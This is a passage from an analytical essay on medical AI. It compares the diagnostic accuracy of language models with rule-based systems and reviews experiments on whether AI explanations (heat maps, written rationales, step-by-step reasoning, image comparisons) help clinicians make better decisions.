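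Other results show how much scores depend on the test. In a study reported in Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67 percent of emergency cases, compared with 55 percent for physicians. *DxDirector* tested older language models on 22,901 cases of rare disease, and the best got only 36 percent right. Language models are also better at naming a final diagnosis than at listing the plausible alternatives, according to HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026). A doctor needs that list early, when deciding which tests to order.

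Exam scores are a poor substitute for tests on whole cases, as *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* argues. If a model gets each of five steps right 90 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all five right in only 59 percent of cases.

Researchers have tested rule-based programs on comparable cases, though apparently not on MAI-DxO's benchmark. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) tested INTERNIST-1, which scored diseases against lists of their typical findings, on 19 cases from the same journal series. The cases contained 43 diagnoses. The program found 25 of them, the patients' own doctors found 28, and the experts who discussed the cases in the journal found 35.

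*Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model for Clinical Diagnoses* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) tested DXplain, a program in use since the 1980s, on 36 unpublished cases. With laboratory results included, DXplain listed the correct diagnosis in 72 percent of cases, ChatGPT in 64 percent and Gemini in 58 percent. The ChatGPT and Gemini versions tested are now old. With so few cases, DXplain's lead could be due to chance. Physicians had also picked out the findings and translated them into DXplain's vocabulary, which is a large part of the work that MAI-DxO does itself.

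Fan and colleagues tested their Prolog system, one of the newer hybrids, on different cases and only against GPT-4o. Nobody can therefore quantify how much accuracy a hospital would lose by insisting on explicit rules for open-ended diagnosis. The loss is probably large, because a rule-based program can't consider a disease or finding missing from its rules.

### Why published comparisons mislead

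Most comparisons are made by people who developed one of the methods being compared. They know how to get the best from their own method and may run the others with standard settings. This bias probably helped machine learning in the weaker studies that Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed, and it may now help hybrids.

Choosing the best of many versions can make a model look more accurate than an equally good one. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80 percent, and tests them all on 400 images. The standard error of each score is two percentage points. If the versions make independent errors, the best score will average nearly 84 percent, while an equally accurate model with only one version will average 80. Real versions share many errors, which shrinks the effect, and a team can avoid it by choosing the version on data separate from the test images.

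Small test sets make even fair comparisons uncertain. The 2.8-point gap between the black box and the bottleneck model on the first skin dataset amounts to 11 images out of 395, and the diabetes model's lead over a random forest was based on even fewer patients.

Comparisons on data from a single hospital tend to favour black boxes, because a flexible model can use shortcuts in the local data, as the rebuilt CheXNet did, while a short score would leave them out. Some of the accuracy a readable model seems to give up may exist only at the hospital that supplied the data. Comparing the models at several new hospitals would show how much of that accuracy is local.

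### From sensitivity to missed cases

A small difference in sensitivity is easier to judge as a number of patients:

extra missed cases = patients × share with the disease × difference in sensitivity

Suppose a hospital tests 10,000 patients for a disease that 1,000 of them have. A black box with 95 percent sensitivity misses 50 cases, and a readable model with 94 percent sensitivity misses 60, ten more. This one-point gap is about the same as the one between the Alzheimer's network and its hybrid. If only 100 of the patients had the disease, the readable model would miss one more case than the black box.

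Clinicians could make up the difference if being able to read the model helped them catch its errors. But they would also catch some of the black box's errors, using their own examination of the patient. The share of the readable model's misses that they would have to catch to break even is:

1 − (black-box misses that clinicians fail to catch ÷ readable model's misses)

| Sensitivity of the readable model | Cases it misses | Share to catch if clinicians catch none of the black box's misses | Share to catch if they catch 20% of them |
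|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 60 | 17% | 33% |
| 90% | 100 | 50% | 60% |
| 85% | 150 | 67% | 73% |

Clinicians might be able to close a one-point gap. To close a ten-point gap, they would have to catch at least two-thirds of the missed cases, which seems unlikely unless the model's mistakes are obvious.

Clinicians who can read a model's reasons can also be led to reject its correct results. The model with 94 percent sensitivity correctly flags 940 patients. If doctors dismiss 1 percent of those results because the reasons look wrong to them, they miss about nine more patients, nearly as many as the original gap. The hospital could lower the model's threshold to catch more cases, but each percentage point of specificity lost would add 90 false alarms among the 9,000 healthy patients.

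Missed cases are also harder to catch than false alarms because a miss usually produces no alert. With the 2HELPS2B score, a neurologist works out the points for every patient, so she may notice when a low score is wrong. If a hospital shows staff only the alerts, nobody will read the reasoning behind a missed case, however readable the model is.

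## Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

Explanations should help clinicians follow a model's advice when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. To test whether they do, researchers have to give clinicians the same advice with and without an explanation, and count the results separately for correct and incorrect advice. Comparing explained advice with no advice cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice.

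The separate counts matter because an explanation that makes people follow all advice more often can still raise their accuracy. If clinicians who reject correct advice always go wrong, and those who reject incorrect advice always get the answer right, then:

change in accuracy = a × (rise in following correct advice) − (1 − a) × (rise in following incorrect advice)

Here a is the share of cases in which the model is right. Suppose an explanation raises the share of correct advice that clinicians follow from 85 to 95 percent, and the share of incorrect advice they follow from 30 to 50 percent. If a is 80 percent, accuracy rises by 4 percentage points (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20). If a is 60 percent, it falls by 2 points (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20). In both cases, clinicians become worse at telling good advice from bad.

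Two earlier experiments made the right comparison, between AI advice with explanations and the same advice without them. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American clinicians advice from deliberately biased models, such as one that overdiagnosed pneumonia in the very old. The biased advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the advice came with heat maps that could have exposed the bias, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and chance could explain the difference between the two falls. Chanda and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations made dermatologists more confident but no more accurate than they were with the same AI alone.

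The wider literature looks more favourable. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, of which 53 dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of these, the explanations or displays made the AI easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate. But 22 showed that the format mattered, and some formats added mental effort or led to over-reliance. The studies differed too much to combine into a single estimate, so the details of the better experiments are more informative than these counts.

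### Skin disease: lay people and primary care physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) reports two large experiments. In one, 623 people without medical training judged whether moles in photographs were melanoma or harmless. In the other, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for photographs of skin disease. Each participant saw 12 images, and the AI was right about 80 percent of the time.

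The team randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays. All four showed the model's prediction and confidence. Three each added one explanation: a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written rationale from GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images. GPT-4V wrote reasons for a prediction made by another network. Its rationale could be plausible, but GPT-4V had no access to what had determined the prediction.

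For lay people, the table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from their own unaided answers.

| Display | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written rationale had the best overall result only because the model was right on 10 of every 12 images. If people behaved the same way with a worse model, the rationale would produce worse results than the prediction alone once the model's accuracy fell below about 58 percent. Lay people also trusted written rationales more than the other explanations, and more so when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor.

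The pattern was different for physicians, whose first diagnosis was right only 11.5 percent of the time without help. The bare prediction raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the written rationale by 17.7. MIT IMES reported this result, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 20.7 points in favour of the bare prediction to 4.4 points in favour of the rationale, so the experiment does not establish that physicians do worse with a rationale than with the bare prediction.

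Incorrect advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever display they used. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, but the accuracy of physicians who diagnose one case in nine correctly can't fall much. If the AI's advice led a physician to switch from one wrong diagnosis to another, her score would not change.

Medical students deferred to the AI more than physicians did on the same task, which supports the explanation based on expertise. However, the study counted people as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right, so a physician who rejected bad advice but then named a different wrong disease would also count as deferential.

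The rationales did help physicians in one way, by making their confidence a better guide to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). That could be useful in practice, because a doctor who knows when she is likely to be wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

### Head scans: annotations and under-reliance

The best evidence that visual explanations help comes from an experiment on diagnosing bleeding inside the skull. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, had 125 participants from ten countries read 50 head CT scans in three separate sessions, one without AI, one with the AI's prediction, and one with the prediction and annotations on the scan. *The Lancet Digital Health* has since published the trial. According to Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic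 Accuracy in Brain Scans*, 50 participants were radiologists, 75 were other physicians or trainees, and the AI's advice was right in 80 percent of cases.

Annotations reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed a bleed. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. A reader who would be right 70 percent of the time unaided would then be right about 81 percent of the time. This gain includes the effect of the advice itself, so it overstates what the annotations added. With annotations, readers were 1.8 seconds faster per scan than without AI, but this difference could be due to chance.

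Gaube and colleagues conclude that rejecting correct advice did more harm than following incorrect advice. This may be partly because more of the advice was correct. If 40 recommendations are correct and ten are incorrect, a reader who rejects 15 percent of the correct ones makes six errors, while one who follows 40 percent of the incorrect ones makes four. With a less accurate model, over-reliance would cause a larger share of the errors.

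How far the result applies to explanations of a model depends on where the annotations came from. The abstract describes them only as annotations that came with the prediction, and Yesil's summary doesn't give their source either. If a radiologist who knew the answer drew them, the trial shows that readers benefit when someone points to the bleed. A heat map from a real model might not point to it. In Jaheen's mammography study, the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell on or near the cancer in only about half of the images.

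An earlier X-ray experiment that Gaube also led, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, had the same ambiguity. The researchers told participants that the advice came from either an AI or a human, so the annotations pointed to a finding whether or not a model was involved. Annotated advice improved the performance of internal and emergency medicine physicians by a statistically significant 5.66 percent. Radiologists improved by 3.41 percent, which was not significant. Radiologists may still have benefited, as the two gains are close, although the title emphasises the benefit to non-experts.

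### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Written reasoning produced better results with specialists than with primary care physicians. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4: a short answer, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a comment on each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

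Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) than those who saw the short answer. Those who saw the list of five diagnoses did not do significantly better than those without AI. The short answers sometimes included a brief reason as well as the diagnosis, and averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the step-by-step answers.

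A more serious flaw in the comparison is that the advice also differed in accuracy. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of 20 cases correctly (80 percent) when asked to reason step by step, and 15 (75 percent) when not. That one extra case could account for up to five of the 7.2 points.

When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the advice was correct, their statistical model still favoured step-by-step reasoning. But when they used only cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, radiologists were right 94.0 percent of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6 percent with the short answer, which was not a significant difference. The percentages suggest that only eight cases met this condition, so the analysis could easily have missed a real benefit.

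The researchers' figures for how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 do not support their belief that the reasoning helps radiologists recognise the model's mistakes.

| Format | Diagnosis right, explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses (first on the list) | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
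| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often with the short answer and with step-by-step reasoning. The longer reasoning mainly mattered when the diagnosis was right but the explanation contained errors. Radiologists then followed the diagnosis 94.0 percent of the time, instead of 81.2. The reasoning seems to have made correct answers more persuasive without making wrong ones easier to detect. The cases in each column differ between formats, so small differences mean little, but the 80 percent for the list of diagnoses is hard to attribute to the cases alone. A list of five diagnoses looks complete, which may discourage radiologists from considering others.

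GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, including those it helped. An explanation that persuaded radiologists to agree with GPT-4 more often would therefore have improved their scores, whether or not the explanation was faithful.

### When accurate descriptions support a wrong diagnosis

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) examined the quality of explanations more closely. Its 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each assessed 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four displays: the AI's finding alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation, or with both. The AI was right 70 percent of the time. Three experienced radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was factually correct.

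Written explanations alone led to significant over-reliance on the advice. Adding a heat map reduced it, and this combination was the most useful type of explanation. The effect of an explanation also depended on whether its quality matched that of the advice.

| | Explanation mostly accurate | Explanation mostly inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's finding right** | Readers accept good advice | Readers doubt good advice |
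| **AI's finding wrong** | Readers accept bad advice | Readers notice the mistake |

An explanation can describe a sign accurately and still support a wrong diagnosis, because the same sign may have several causes. For example, an explanation might correctly describe a cloudy area at the base of the left lung but attribute it to pneumonia when part of the lung has collapsed. A clinician who carefully checks the explanation against the X-ray would see the cloudy area and could accept the wrong diagnosis.

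This result implies that developers who make explanations more accurate without improving the model would help readers accept its correct findings, but would also remove the obvious errors that now help readers reject its incorrect ones.

### Sonographers and a prototype network

In the experiments so far, a separate method or a language model produced the explanations. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype network, which computes its answer by comparing parts of a new image with parts of old ones. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images of their heads. They looked at 65 images at each of three stages, first without the model, then with its estimate, and then with both the estimate and the image comparisons behind it.

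The model's estimate reduced the group's average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further improvement was not significant. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice could account for some of the change. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so anyone who copied its estimates would have done better than the group did at any stage.

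To measure how far people relied on the model, the team used a quantity called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − model's estimate)

The average weight of advice was 0.65 with the model's estimate alone and 0.71 with explanations, again not a significant change. A weight of 0.65 means, for example, that a sonographer who first estimated 200 days and then saw the model's estimate of 220 would settle on 213, moving 13 of the 20 days towards the model's estimate.

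The researchers also measured appropriate reliance. A sonographer relies appropriately if she moves towards the model's estimate when it is closer to the truth than her first estimate, and not otherwise. With this measure, the researchers did not have to decide how many days off an estimate can be and still count as correct. Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8 to 69.2 percent of images, but this increase could also be due to chance.

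Results varied widely between participants around these averages. With explanations, error fell for six participants, by 7.1 days for two of them, and rose for four, by up to 4.6 days. One participant said that the explanations showed which area the model was using and improved their trust and understanding. Another said that they "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought"; this participant's error rose by 4.4 days.

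Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to be those who improved. This is unusual, since people's opinions of explanations are often a poor guide to their effect. Nothing Nicolson and colleagues recorded beforehand, including age, experience and attitude to AI, predicted who would benefit. But with ten participants, the study could have detected only very strong predictors.

The explanations made participants slightly more confident but did not increase their trust. Their average comfort with using such algorithms in their own practice fell from 4.3 out of 5 at the start of the study to 3.5 at the end. Sonographers normally estimate age by measuring the head and comparing the result with a growth chart. The network showed them patches of other images that it rated as similar, and one participant complained that these were often unrelated to the image on the screen.

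### Scrambled explanations

In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested whether a false explanation helps clinicians as much as a real one, as it should if they benefit from any explanation that looks professional. They used a system that recommends insulin doses. The system explains each dose by listing the ten most important factors behind it, including pairs of factors that act together, with a number for how much each raised or lowered the dose.

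Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with the recommended dose, and then with the dose and its explanation. A panel of three specialists supplied the reference doses.

| | Alone | With recommended dose | With dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (units of insulin) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence (out of 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The explained dose was significantly better than no AI, but not significantly better than the dose alone. Less experienced clinicians gained the most.

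For ten cases, the researchers then secretly scrambled the explanation by attaching the numbers to the wrong factors, but kept the recommended dose the same. The benefit shrank and, for some clinicians, turned into harm. Less experienced clinicians were particularly affected. The clinicians must therefore have been reading the explanations, and a nonsensical one could lead them to reject good advice.

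The size of the harm is hard to judge because the benefit score combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence. A clinician who sensibly became less confident after reading nonsense would therefore score lower. The estimate is also imprecise because it comes from ten cases and eight clinicians.

Scrambling made the explanations medically implausible, so the experiment shows that clinicians react to implausibility, but not that they can recognise an unfaithful explanation that makes medical sense. This system could well produce such an explanation. Three specialists had reviewed its explanations, and engineers had added constraints until the explanations agreed with medical knowledge. This raised the overlap with the factors experts considered important from 58.6 to 80.6 percent, but did not change the dosing network. If the network wrongly lowered a dose because blood sugar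 had risen, the constraints would tend to hide that fault from the doctor.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A common proposal for reducing over-reliance is to have clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Xu and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning participants to answer before or after seeing the AI's diagnosis, then letting everyone decide again. Among physicians who received written rationales, seeing the AI's diagnosis first raised the share whom the study classed as deferential by 19 percentage points. The Columbia DBMI news article *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* presents this effect as the weak point in physicians' resistance to bad advice.

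In Xu and colleagues' study, seeing the AI's advice before making their own decision led people to worse outcomes when the advice was wrong. But whether they saw the advice before or after deciding made no significant difference to final accuracy, for physicians or lay people. This would be expected if seeing the advice first makes people follow both good and bad advice more often. The accuracy figures are therefore weaker support for letting clinicians decide first than the "clear evidence" Xu and colleagues describe.

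*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a newer, more discouraging randomised trial, published in *npj Digital Medicine*, in which an AI helped 48 physicians classify heart sounds. As the researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90 percent to zero, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 percent. Only 12.5 percent of them volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 37.5 percent said so when asked directly.

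Some of the physicians had to form their own view before they saw the AI's answer, but this did not improve their performance. In the last block, when the AI was always wrong, they were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. With so few participants, this difference might not recur, but it does not support the idea that deciding first protects against a failing system. The AI also failed far more abruptly than most systems do in practice, which should have made the failure easier to notice.

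Committing to an answer before seeing the software's suggestion can help only if the doctor's answer is likely to be right. The primary care physicians in the skin study would have started with the wrong diagnosis about eight times in nine. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on older diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. The best order may therefore depend on whether the doctor or the software is more likely to be right, which a hospital could measure for each task.

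According to MIT IMES, the skin researchers favour a variation in which the doctor gives a hypothesis and the AI then suggests other conditions to consider. The software would widen the search instead of supplying a diagnosis. But in Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists given a list of five diagnoses followed the first one even when it was wrong, which is a reason for caution.

### Why the results conflict

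Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. The table shows the effect of adding explanations to the same kind of advice in the four experiments that reported the difference as a number.

| Task | Explanation | Difference from advice with little or no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Skin disease, 153 primary care physicians | Written rationale | 8.1 points less accurate (from 20.7 less to 4.4 more) |
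| Radiology cases, 101 radiologists | Step-by-step reasoning | 7.2 points more accurate (from 0.3 to 14.2 more) |
| Age of a fetus, ten clinicians | Image comparisons | 1.4 days less error, not significant |
| Insulin dose, eight clinicians | List of factors | 0.12 units less error, not significant |

The first two results are in opposite directions, but their confidence intervals overlap, and both are compatible with a true benefit of two or three percentage points. Explanations may therefore have a small positive effect that experiments of this size can't measure reliably, though the tasks differ enough that the effect may vary between them.

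How much an explanation could help depends on the task. If a model points to a small bleed on a CT scan, the reader can look there and see it. Open-ended diagnosis is different because the hard part is thinking of the right disease and weighing it against others. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) found that AI improved detection in randomised trials of mammography and colonoscopy. In the review's only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The doctors with access could ask GPT-4 for as much explanation as they wanted, but they still gained little of its advantage.

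Lay people, medical students and junior doctors usually respond more strongly to explanations than experienced clinicians do, whether this helps or harms them. Xu suggests in Columbia DBMI's article that an expert can test an explanation against what she knows, while for a less experienced user "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence". The radiologists are a partial exception, since they averaged nearly 14 years of medical experience and still followed correct advice more often when it came with long but faulty reasoning. Among the sonographers, experience did not predict who would benefit.

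The most important factor in whether an explanation helps is probably whether the clinician can check it against the patient. A radiologist can look for an annotated bleed on the scan, and a doctor can look up whether blood sugar rose after lunch. The sonographers had no similar way to check that a patch of one fetal skull resembled a patch of another in a way that indicated age.

A finding must help distinguish between diagnoses as well as be possible to check. Suppose a doctor considers pneumonia and a collapsed lung equally likely. If a cloudy area appears in 90 percent of pneumonias and 80 percent of collapsed lungs, confirming it raises the probability of pneumonia only from 50 to 53 percent. Confirming a sign that appears in 60 percent of pneumonias and 10 percent of collapsed lungs would raise it to 86 percent. An explanation that mentions only the cloudy area is accurate and easy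 to verify, but it should barely change the doctor's mind. Participants in Kayser and colleagues' study seem to have given such explanations more weight than they warrant.

An explanation that a clinician can check can be useful even if it is not faithful to the model's reasoning. A mark on a real bleed helps the reader find it, even if the network relied on something else. In that case the mark is a second piece of advice about the patient, and hospitals can judge it by how often it is right. It cannot warn the reader that the model reached its answer for a bad reason, which people also expect explanations to do. Jabbour and colleagues came closest to testing this directly, and their heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm from biased advice.

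### Rule-based explanations from hybrid models

None of these experiments tested whether clinicians make better decisions when they can see the rules behind an answer, which is the main claim for hybrid models. A suitable experiment would randomly assign clinicians to receive a hybrid model's advice with or without its findings and rules. For the hybrid systems described earlier, the closest evidence comes from simulated corrections and expert ratings of their explanations. Stan and colleagues found few studies with human participants.

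The closest experiment compared layouts for explanations. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 general practitioners diagnosed lung disease with a conversational AI whose explanations took four forms: a decision tree, a flowchart, a table, or text with the key evidence highlighted. Every participant used all four, at two levels of AI reliability. The decision tree is much like the rules of a hybrid model, since each branch depends on a stated condition.

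The format had no significant effect on accuracy. Clinicians rated highlighted text highest for trust and preference, although decision trees required the least mental effort. Flowcharts took the longest to use.

The experiment was unlikely to find a difference in accuracy, because participants chose from three diagnoses and were right 97.5 percent of the time with the more reliable AI and 95.5 percent with the less reliable one. It also had no group without explanations. Unlike rules that make the decision in a hybrid model, the decision trees only displayed the AI's reasons, so changing a branch would not have changed the diagnosis.

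The other experiments suggest what might happen with real rules. A radiologist can check both findings in the pleural effusion rule on the X-ray, which the sonographers could not do with their image comparisons. She can also correct a wrong finding, which participants in these experiments could not do. But if both findings are present and have another cause, she would be in the same position as Kayser and colleagues' readers, with an accurate description that supports a wrong diagnosis. A rule might make that diagnosis even more convincing, because the diagnosis would follow logically from two findings she had just confirmed.
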